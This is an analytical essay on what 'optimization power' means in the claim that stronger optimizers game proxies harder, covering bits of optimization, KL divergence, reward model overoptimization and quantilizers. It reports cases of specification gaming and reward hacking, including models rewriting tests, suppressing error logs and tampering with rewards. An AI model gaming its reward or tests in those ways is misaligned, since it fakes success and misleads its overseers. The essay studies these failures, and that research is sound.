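# What "optimization power" means in the claim that stronger optimizers game proxies harder

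## The claim and the quantities it could be about

Specification gaming is behaviour that earns a high score on a stated objective without achieving what the people who set the objective wanted. In a standard example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Grasping a block and placing it on another is fairly difficult, and the arm instead flipped the red block over, which left its bottom face pointing up, high enough to collect the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retell this case in *Specification gaming*, which draws on a collection of around 60 cases.

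Many AI safety researchers treat harmless cases like the flipped Lego block as small, early versions of something much worse. They use "optimizer" for any process that pushes a score upwards, whether a training algorithm, a search program or a trained system with a goal. On their account, a weak optimizer exploits the flaws in its objective harmlessly, a stronger one exploits them more, and a very strong one does so catastrophically. The only difference between them is the amount of "optimization power", or "optimization pressure". The argument is easy to follow, but it is much harder to say what that quantity is.

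### The continuum claim

Stating the argument properly takes a little vocabulary. The proxy is the measurable score that developers select or train a system to raise, which in the Lego case is the height of a block's face. The true objective is what they actually want, a red block on a blue one. When the proxy takes the form of a reward, specification gaming also goes by the name of reward hacking. The argument then runs:

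1. Every practical proxy departs from the true objective somewhere.
2. Stronger optimization finds more of these departures, and more damaging ones.
3. Strength of optimization is one scale, and both the robot arm and a future superhuman AI have a place on it.
4. So today's specification gaming and a future catastrophe lie on one line and differ only in degree.

The conclusion is the continuum claim.

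Few people dispute that proxies are imperfect. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, attributes the problem to the usual design of machine learning, in which somebody has to write down an objective, and good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex. Its example is a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin hid trash in a corner and tore off small pieces to trade for a fish each.

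Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the idea that stronger optimizers uncover flaws by comparing two learning algorithms given a slightly wrong specification. A very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and so stay closer to what the designers meant. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe an escalation from padded answers to rewritten tests and suppressed error logs, and warn that "a harmless shortcut in a controlled test can scale into a massive failure". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, concede that most recorded cases are benign, but worry that as systems grow more capable, "the unintended behavior will become increasingly dangerous".

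Writers differ on what grows when an optimizer gets stronger. For Krakovna and colleagues, it is the quality of the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues write in one passage that models climb their ladder as optimization pressure intensifies, and in another that models climb it as their capabilities increase, as if the two were the same.

Marklund and colleagues are the most useful of the three here because they define the scale explicitly. Their agent weighs its expected proxy score, multiplied by a number λ, against a penalty for moving away from a useless but harmless starting behaviour. They interpret λ as optimization pressure and describe lowering it as constraining the agent's capabilities. But the penalty restricts the agent's behaviour without changing what it is capable of. They also prove results for only two points on the scale and leave open what happens between them. Under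 fairly strong assumptions about how true rewards are distributed, an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes the proxy does catastrophically badly, unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true objective. And for some proxy and some setting of λ, the agent does better than the harmless starting behaviour.

The step to catastrophe has its own critics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that misalignment in the everyday sense is not enough to cause one. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that object far too little to disempowering people, which is a much stronger claim than that their reward is slightly off. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence on reward hacking as a contributor to loss of control "weakly plausible",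 a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. They had two studies with positive results, including gaming that generalized from simple tricks to tampering with the reward itself, but at low rates and in artificial settings. Their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it reveals little about stronger ones. These doubts would remain even if strength were a single scale. That premise needs the most attention, because the rest of the argument depends on it and hardly anyone defends it.

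### Policies, reward models and KL divergence

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. Training adjusts the policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to a probability for each action or output. For a language model, the outputs are pieces of text. A language model can already do a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, because developers first pretrain it, without using the proxy, to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing.

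Developers train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop that follows. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy, normally the model before this training.

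A reward model is a proxy, so its score can diverge from what people want. Measuring the gap with human judges is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label the training data for smaller proxy models, and could then score any policy with both the gold model and a proxy. In experiments of this kind, the gold score stands in for the true objective.

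Developers can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy further. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which changes the answers that users receive.

Both methods change which outputs appear and how often, and the usual measure of the change is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy π₀ it is

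KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln[ π(x) / π₀(x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. Base 2 gives bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a policy can produce only two outputs, A with probability 10% and B with probability 90%, and A scores well on the proxy. If training raises the probability of A to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. Raising it to 90% would give a divergence of 1.76 nats, and raising it to 100% would give 2.30. Best-of-n with n = 7 produces A about 52% of the time, since that is the chance that at least one of seven draws is A. These figures are the same whether A is a better answer or a trick that exploits the proxy.

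Real answers are long and seldom get the same proxy score. For that case, Gao and colleagues use a formula in which best-of-n sampling shifts the distribution by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Increasing the number of draws sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, raises the shift from about 6 nats to about 10. So even within one method, two plausible measures of strength, the number of draws and the size of the shift, can grow at very different rates.

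### What "gaming harder" could mean

"Harder" turns out to be as slippery as "stronger". Suppose that the proxy equals the true score plus random noise, that the two are independent, and that both are normally distributed around zero with the same spread. Someone who selects outputs for a high proxy score then gets, on average, half of what the score seemed to promise, because half of the selection went to luck. (Gao and colleagues give the general formula, in which the split follows the variances.)

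| Proxy score | True score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |

The shortfall is the proxy score minus the true score, on a common scale. Both the shortfall and the true score triple from the top of the table to the bottom. Similarly, when an employer hires the top scorers on a noisy test, tighter selection produces better staff, even though their ability falls further below their test scores. If this kind of noise were the only problem, more optimization would always be worth having, and the line in the continuum claim could continue indefinitely without reaching a catastrophe.

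In a decline, the true score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, as it would if a proxy score of 8 in the example came with a true score of only 2. Gao and colleagues observed declines, in which the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. They concluded that well-behaved noise could not be the only cause, and they mainly suspected that the reward model was failing on outputs unlike those in its training data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), named after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, measures declines by subtracting the peak true reward from the true reward at full optimization pressure. In the example, that is 2 − 3 = −1. Wang and colleagues cite a definition by Joar Skalse and others that reserves the term reward hacking for declines, so nothing in the table above is reward hacking under that definition.

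Whether a designer gets a shortfall or a decline may depend more on the proxy's errors than on the optimizer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results on what happens as selection on a proxy becomes extreme. Under the same pressure, optimization stays useful when very large values are more common in the true objective than in the error, but it becomes useless and then harmful as very large errors become relatively more common.

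People also use "harder gaming" to mean a higher exploit rate, the share of runs in which a system takes an unintended route to a high score. A higher exploit rate does not always mean a larger shortfall. Suppose one system exploits a flaw in 40% of its runs and gains 1 undeserved point each time, while another does so in 2% of its runs and gains 50. The second system games one-twentieth as often, but its average shortfall is 1.0 points, compared with 0.4 for the first. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) contains a toy model in which an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, the frequency of its hacks and their severity. When the AI raises its score without raising its KL divergence, its hacks become more severe, while either their frequency or the quality of its answers falls. An evaluator who tracked only the exploit rate could therefore miss that the problem was getting worse, because the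 rate might be falling.

### What "stronger" could count

There seems to be no agreed unit for an optimizer's strength. The obvious candidate comes from Yudkowsky (2008), *Measuring Optimization Power*, which proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference and calculating the share that rank at least as high as the one achieved. If the share is 1 in 1,024, the optimizer has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. *How to measure optimisation power*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asked whether anyone had a fully defined measure, and the replies disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's was useful.

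The table compares this measure with six others that people might have in mind. The last column applies each measure to the same case, a very large pretrained language model, trained only a little against the proxy, that answers each question once.

| Quantity | What it counts | Unit | Large model, lightly trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of optimization | How small a share of possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one achieved | Bits | Few or very many, depending on the baseline |
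| KL divergence | How far the distribution of outputs has moved from the reference policy | Nats or bits | Small |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations spent on training or running the system | Floating-point operations | Huge in total, small for the training on the proxy |
| Training steps | Updates made against the proxy | Updates | Few |
| Model capacity | Size of the network | Parameters | Very large |
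| Search breadth | Candidates compared at run time | Candidates | One |
| Planning depth | Steps ahead that the system evaluates before it acts | Steps | None built in |

Bits and KL divergence describe a result, while the other quantities describe what went into it. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* draws nearly the same distinction between power, which an outside observer can see, and effort, which depends on how the search works. Some researchers combine several inputs under one name. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) does this with model size, training steps, and the actions and observations available to an agent.

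Yudkowsky's measure in bits requires somebody to choose the space of outcomes and how to weight them, and that choice determines the count here. Almost any sentence from a large pretrained model ranks far higher on a proxy for helpfulness than random strings of letters do, so the count is very large if those strings are the baseline. The same sentence may be typical of the answers the model gave before it was trained on the proxy, and the count is close to zero if those answers are the baseline.

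In practice these quantities usually rise together, so it is easy to overlook how much they can vary independently. A laboratory with more money can build larger networks, train them for longer and sample more answers from them. When all of these increase at once, people can make the claim without specifying which increase is supposed to make the gaming worse.

Suppose a model with several hundred billion parameters has had fifty updates against a reward model, while a network a thousandth of its size has had fifty thousand updates against the same reward model and has moved a long way from its reference policy. The large model is much the stronger optimizer if optimization power means capacity, but the small one is stronger if it means training steps or KL divergence. The continuum claim predicts that the stronger optimizer will game the proxy harder, so either result would confirm it until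 someone specifies which quantity they mean.

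## The view that optimization is one quantity, measured in bits

If optimization strength is a single scale, it needs a measure that applies to natural selection, human engineers and AI systems. That rules out parameter counts, which mean nothing for natural selection, and counts of training updates, which mean nothing for a human engineer. The most serious candidate is bits of optimization, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, proposed with this kind of generality in mind.

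### Counting the bits

The share of outcomes in *Measuring Optimization Power* depends on a preference ordering and on a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. If there are finitely many outcomes, it is enough to count them. As a formula:

bits = −log₂(weight of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / total weight)

The second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. A one-in-a-million outcome is worth log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the target, so a 40-bit target is about a million times smaller than a 20-bit one. Later writers usually treat the weights as probabilities, so the share is the chance of doing at least this well without an optimizer.

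Everyday objects can score very highly. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008) considers a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner nearly always makes the car worse. Faster and safer cars exist, so the Corolla's designers did not find the best arrangement, but only a tiny fraction of arrangements are as good as theirs.

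This measure is attractive because an observer can score the outcomes of natural selection, a chess program or a team of engineers without knowing how the process works. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky compares using IQ tests for this purpose to judging an aeroplane by a test standardized on pigeons. He also doesn't use the utility that a system achieves, because utilities have no natural zero or unit and so can't be used to compare systems with different goals, whereas the rarity of an outcome is a plain number.

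Yudkowsky also wanted a definition that counts creative shortcuts, such as plucking the opponent's queen off the chessboard. By this standard, the high reward of the robot arm that flipped the Lego block counts in full. This fits the continuum claim well because it puts an exploit and an intended solution on the same scale. It also means that we cannot tell from the number of bits which of the two has occurred.

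Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. He treats the measure as an ideal, much as statisticians treat exact Bayesian updating.

### From bits to gaming

The proxy and the true objective each rank the outcomes, so a single outcome has two bit counts, which can differ greatly. Suppose a system can give 1,024 equally weighted answers. The proxy ranks 1,023 of them correctly but puts the worst answer at the top because that answer exploits a flaw. An optimizer that is sure to exert at least b bits on the proxy must land in the top 1/2^b of the proxy's ranking, so 2 bits means the top quarter. The results below assume that it is equally likely to land on any answer in that range.

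| Minimum bits on the proxy | Answers in range | Chance of the exploit | True quality (average share of other answers beaten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.4% | 87% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 95% |
| 8 | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The answer in the final row has 10 bits on the proxy and 0 bits on the true objective, since every possible answer is at least as good by that objective. The rows fit the continuum claim's prediction that a little optimization helps, somewhat more helps further, and a lot is disastrous.

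But the pattern depends on where the exploit ranks on the proxy. If the proxy ranked all 1,024 answers correctly, 10 bits of optimization would produce the best answer. If the exploit ranked 100th, an optimizer exerting at least 3 bits could still choose it, but one exerting at least 4 bits never would, so the stronger optimizer would game the proxy less.

Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives a more general reason to expect trouble from strong optimization. If you draw 10 random numbers between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499, the pick comes from the upper end about 51% of the time and from the lower end about 49% of the time. Replacing 0.499 with 0.501 swaps the two percentages, which makes little difference. With 1,000 draws, the split is about 93% to 7%. With a million draws, which amounts to about 20 bits of selection, the pick is almost certain to be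 close to 1 when the reference point is 0.499 and close to 0 when it is 0.501.

So an error in the target that makes no practical difference under weak optimization can determine the whole result under strong optimization. This is probably the best argument that more bits of optimization lead to more gaming. It still needs a premise about how good the extreme options are, because a number near 0 might be just as good as a number near 1. And if the error has almost no visible effect at 10 draws, mild gaming in weak systems is a poor guide to what strong systems will do, even if Garrabrant is right.

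*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, examines when the premise about extremes holds. A graph in the paper shows true utility rising and then falling as "optimization power" increases, but the axis for optimization power has no unit. The underlying model, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), assumes only that a sequence of states approaches the highest feasible proxy score, by any route and at any speed.

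In one of the examples, happiness and beauty compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only happiness. A world that starts with 3 units of each ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so total value falls from 6 to 4.25. In another, two goods compete for one budget, but the good that the proxy counts is worth twice as much as the other, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility. The optimizer reaches the top of the proxy's ordering in both worlds, so its strength cannot explain why only one of them loses value. Neth looks for the explanation in how the true utility function treats what the proxy leaves out.

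### Baselines, payoffs and resources

Even if more bits did tend to mean worse gaming, we would still need to compare the bits of very different systems, and the choice of baseline makes this hard. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed definitions, points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and difficult in a desert. The same person with the same preferences would therefore be credited with more bits for getting one in the desert, so the measure depends partly on the surroundings. The commenter also suspects that most of the problem is working out how likely the taco was by default, because the default did not happen and has to come from somebody's beliefs.

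A reply in the same discussion gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy. With it, the room is tidy, so the robot has exerted 11 bits of optimization. Learning exactly how the robot works does not reduce this figure, because the 1 in 2,048 chance is for the room without the robot. An experimenter could estimate the figure by setting up the same messy room repeatedly, with and without the robot.

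This answer works well for one robot in one room, but the same robot exerts just 1 bit of optimization in a room that would have been tidy half the time anyway. Comparing a Lego-stacking arm with a superhuman AI would require a baseline that makes sense for both, and it is unclear what that would be.

The ordering raises a similar worry. The economist Robin Hanson observed that, without some restriction on what a system might prefer, any behaviour could count as optimizing something. Yudkowsky replied that an ordering is worth attributing to a system only if it helps to predict outcomes in advance. Specification gaming largely avoids this problem, since the proxy supplies the ordering. But the proxy does not settle when to measure the result, which *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) identifies as a free choice. For example, if a robot has a room tidy at noon and wrecked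 by evening, the result depends on the time chosen.

Stuart Armstrong objects that many bits of optimization can bring little improvement. In *How to measure optimisation power*, he imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and says such an AI is nothing to fear. Commenters replied that this is a merit of the measure, because it reveals a problem with little room for improvement. Suppose solutions score between 0 and 1, and half of them score at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

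I̶t is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't help the continuum claim, which needs bits to keep pace with harm.

A few bits of optimization can also have a large effect. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes a switch whose unknown position will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely, forcing the switch into the right one takes one bit.

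A rare outcome can also be easy to produce. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compares two tasks that each require a string of 10 million binary digits. In the first, the string must be all zeros or all ones, so only two strings qualify and success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although writing the song is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the repetitive string looks easy only to someone who has already spotted the short program that prints it. A searcher guessing blindly would be less likely to find it than to find a pleasant song.

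That reply keeps the definition consistent, but real optimizers do not guess blindly, which matters for gaming. One kind of search may easily find an exploit that makes up one in a trillion possible outcomes, while another may be unable to find it. An exploit's rarity is therefore a poor guide to how strong a system has to be to find it.

Hanson's best-known complaint was that bits do not distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Someone who buys a phone ends up with the same phone as someone who designs and builds one. Yudkowsky answered by defining intelligence as efficient optimization and dividing the bits by the resources used. On this view, natural selection is powerful but stupid, because it needed 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments.

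Hanson replied that simple division makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving". In Yudkowsky's own example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but random guessing at one operation per guess would reach about 40 bits after a trillion guesses and only about 41 after two trillion. The first mind therefore does no better than guessing, and the second beats it by about 39 bits.

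Hanson preferred the economists' production function, which relates output to each input separately. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work without market prices or a known utility function. He conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one mind above another if it does better with the same resources, but leaves some pairs of minds unranked.

For proxy gaming, it may be better not to divide the number of bits by the resources used. An exploit does the same damage whether the optimizer found it through ingenuity or by using more resources. But a developer can't tell from the raw count whether a larger network, longer training or more samples made the difference.

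### Replacing ranks with utilities

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The natural fix is to use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel explored this approach in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and a sequel. They hoped to do for optimization what Claude Shannon did for information when he showed how to measure it in bits, regardless of what the message was about.

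An example with three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 and equally likely by default, illustrates the weakness of ranks. Yudkowsky's formula gives them 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. An action that could lead to several outcomes gets the average of their bits.

| Action | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the default alone | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Get 3 for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Toss a coin for 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 |

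The certain 3 has the highest expected utility but the fewest bits. The coin toss has the most bits, even though it is worse than doing nothing.

One of their early attempts at a repair measured each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. The best outcome in the example then scores 0.81 bits. But adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits, even though an impossible outcome should not affect the measure.

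MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote down what a good measure should do. Six of their requirements are formal:

1. Small changes in the default, the action or the utilities produce only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
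5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Choosing at random between two actions scores the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should offer insight that expected utility does not.

Their Proposition 1 establishes that the first six leave very little room. Requirement 6 means that every outcome must have a score of its own, which the measure then averages. By requirement 5, those scores must rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. A classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that two sets of numbers can do this only if they differ by nothing more than a choice of zero and unit. Requirement 4 fixes the zero, and the result is

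score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) / c

where c is a positive number that sets the unit. It can depend on the default and the utilities, but not on the action. One option is the gap in utility between two chosen outcomes. Another, which a commenter had suggested, is the standard deviation of utility under the default, as long as that is not zero. The certain 3 then scores 0.39 and the coin toss scores −0.20.

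These scores are sensible, but they are only expected utility in different units. The paper calls the result moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven requirements, though some cleverly chosen c might still turn out to be interesting. The difficulty for the continuum claim is that the formula does not supply a common unit for a robot arm and a chess program, so somebody has to choose one.

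Alex Altair, who had once attempted a utility-based definition, thinks it is a mistake to look for utilities. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that optimization only means moving up an ordering. Agents need utilities because they have to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a good outcome and a 60% chance of a better one. Natural selection doesn't choose between gambles, and neither does gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its error. Altair also works with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so he doesn't need to average bits across outcomes. The coin toss in the table is therefore not a counterexample for him, and one person who replied to him conceded that the flaw in Yudkowsky's definition might not be so big.

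Altair's defence seems sound for the systems he has in mind. It fits language models less well, because the same model can give a different answer each time and developers care about the average quality of its answers. An ordering can show that the true score has declined, but not by how much.

Garrabrant suggested a way to keep the first five requirements by giving up the sixth. His measure uses KL divergence to gauge how much an action disturbs the default. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high. If the action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to the default level.

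In the example, getting 3 for certain raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3. The smallest change to the default probabilities that gives the same increase moves them from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so this action scores 0.14 bits. The coin toss scores about −0.02 and the default scores zero, so the three actions are now in the right order.

Without requirement 6, the score of a gamble is no longer the average of the scores of its possible results, so the measure has no counterpart to the bits that Yudkowsky assigns to a single outcome. Garrabrant's version also puts the default first in the KL divergence, so any action that guarantees the best outcome scores infinitely many bits, whether there were three possible outcomes or a trillion. With the order reversed, guaranteeing the 4 in the example would score 1.58 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's formula. In either order, movement that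 does nothing for the objective adds nothing to the score, whereas the KL divergence on its own includes all movement away from the default.

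## The view that optimization is distance from a reference policy

Counting all movement away from a default is a flaw when measuring achievement, but it makes more sense when measuring risk. A proxy is only reliable for the kind of behaviour its makers considered. A reward model learns from comparisons between an earlier model's answers, and a designer who writes a reward by hand imagines a range of ordinary behaviour. The further a policy moves from that behaviour, the more often the proxy scores behaviour that nobody checked. On this view, the strength of optimization is how far the policy has moved, and gaming gets worse with distance.

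Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) gives the example of a paperclip factory. Among ordinary factories, those that make more paperclips tend to be more useful to their owners. But a factory that makes an extremely high number of paperclips is probably bad for its owner, because the correlation between output and usefulness doesn't hold at the extremes.

The reference policy is usually easy to find, unlike the baseline for measuring optimization in bits, because developers have a copy of the model from before they trained it on the proxy. They can estimate how far the new policy has moved from that copy and stop training when it has moved too far.

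### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a design for an agent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximizes its winnings will crash the market if that makes the most money. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a human trader might take, weighted by how likely the trader is to take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random.

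This puts a limit on the damage, and the proof is short. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest to make the probabilities sum to 1, so it takes action a with probability at most γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be whatever harm the proxy leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. Then

expected harm = Σ p(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] · c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under γ

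where p(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. With q = 1/100, the expected harm is at most 100 times what the trusted distribution would cause. Suppose that one in a million of the trader's actions would crash the market, and that crashing it earns the highest proxy score of all. The quantilizer crashes the market one time in 10,000, whereas a maximizer does so every time. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful for this to work.

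The optimizers in the previous section's table of 1,024 answers were in effect quantilizers. An optimizer that is equally likely to choose any answer in the top 1/32 of the proxy's ranking is a quantilizer with q = 1/32, and its chance of choosing the exploit was 32 times the default chance. The two views also give matching amounts of optimization in this case. A quantilizer exerts at least log₂(1/q) bits on the proxy, and its KL divergence from the trusted distribution is exactly log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 1/100, log₂(1/q) is 6.64 bits, or 4.61 nats.

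Limiting an agent's distance from a reference policy has an advantage over capping the proxy score it aims for. An agent that only has to reach a certain score might build a maximizer to do so, since nothing rules out bizarre means. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximizer is rare under γ. MIRI reports that Taylor proved quantilizers optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense.

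The guarantee depends heavily on the trusted distribution. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives a reason to trust human demonstrations: people may forget to penalize some possible failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. But if the expected harm from ordinary actions is already large, a limit of 100 times that harm is not reassuring.

Quantilizers also behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps, each of which a person would take one time in 1,000, so that a person would complete the sequence one time in a billion. If each step ranks in the top 1% when its turn comes, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 takes it one time in 10 and completes the sequence one time in 1,000. Over three decisions, the risk has grown by a factor of 100³, or a million. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer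 as more of a theoretical tool than a design somebody could build.

### Gold scores as a function of distance

The bound on quantilizers describes the worst case. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment to measure what typically happens as a policy moves away from its reference. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which they kept a tenth for testing. The policy was usually a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human demonstrations. They then optimized it against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

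They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Moving a fair coin to 60% heads gives a divergence of about 0.02 nats, and moving it twice as far, to 70%, gives about 0.08. With the reference policy's score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

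where α and β take different values for the two methods. In the best-of-n curve, α is the rate at which the gold score rises at the start, and β controls how quickly that gain turns into a loss. Its peak is at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is back to where it began. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

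The table shows both curves with invented coefficients (α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning).

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.29 |

The two coefficients seem to reflect different faults in the proxy. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so if its slope exceeds α, some of the optimization has gone into noise from the start. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers, as the distance view would predict. Larger reward models had smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with reward model size, so a larger reward model helped almost entirely by letting the policy move further before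 the gains ran out.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to 10 nats, the curve still predicted the gold scores well.

The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions, though. One of the questions was what is full of holes but still holds water. The winner among ten draws was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The winner among a hundred draws was an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The winner among 30,000 draws was an answer about a pothole, which had the highest gold score of the three, 0.55.

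If the trouble comes from leaving the region where the proxy is reliable, fresh human judgements should help, because they extend that region. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for a developer who trains a new reward model at k points along the way. Assume that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up. Each stage then covers a distance of d/k, and the total is

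k × (d/k) × [α − β ln(d/k)] = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain from retraining is therefore βd ln k. With the invented coefficients, four stages covering a total distance of d = 5 would raise the final gold score from 1.29 to about 2.33. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and the formula must fail at some point because dividing the same distance into more stages can't keep raising the score forever.

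A penalty on KL divergence let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the reference policy, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

In both the invented table and the real results, the two methods reach very different gold scores at the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for similar gains, and further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that KL divergence is an inadequate measure of the amount of optimization and that researchers should not use it to compare different algorithms.

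Part of the explanation is how each method moves away from the reference policy. Best-of-n only picks from the reference policy's answers, so its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of updates.

A deeper problem is that the distance also counts changes that affect neither score. Suppose a model used to begin one answer in 1,000 with a particular greeting, and training makes it do so every time. If the greeting doesn't affect either reward model's score, nothing important has changed, but the policy has moved by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves it less, by 5.9 nats.

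A small move away from the reference policy can also matter a great deal. If a model deletes a user's files in one run in a million, and training raises this to one run in 100, deletions become 10,000 times more frequent, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

The proxy score is another possible measure of optimization, since both methods raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and then peaked at a higher gold score. But a proxy score has no meaning outside its own reward model, so it can't be used to compare how strongly a chatbot and a robot arm have been optimized.

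KL divergence can't compare different systems on one scale either, because it depends on the reference policy, which may be random twitching for one system and fluent English for another. For a single method and reference policy, it gave clean, predictable trends, and in a small test, policy size barely affected the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. That makes it a good gauge for a developer running one kind of training, but the continuum claim requires a measure that works across different systems.

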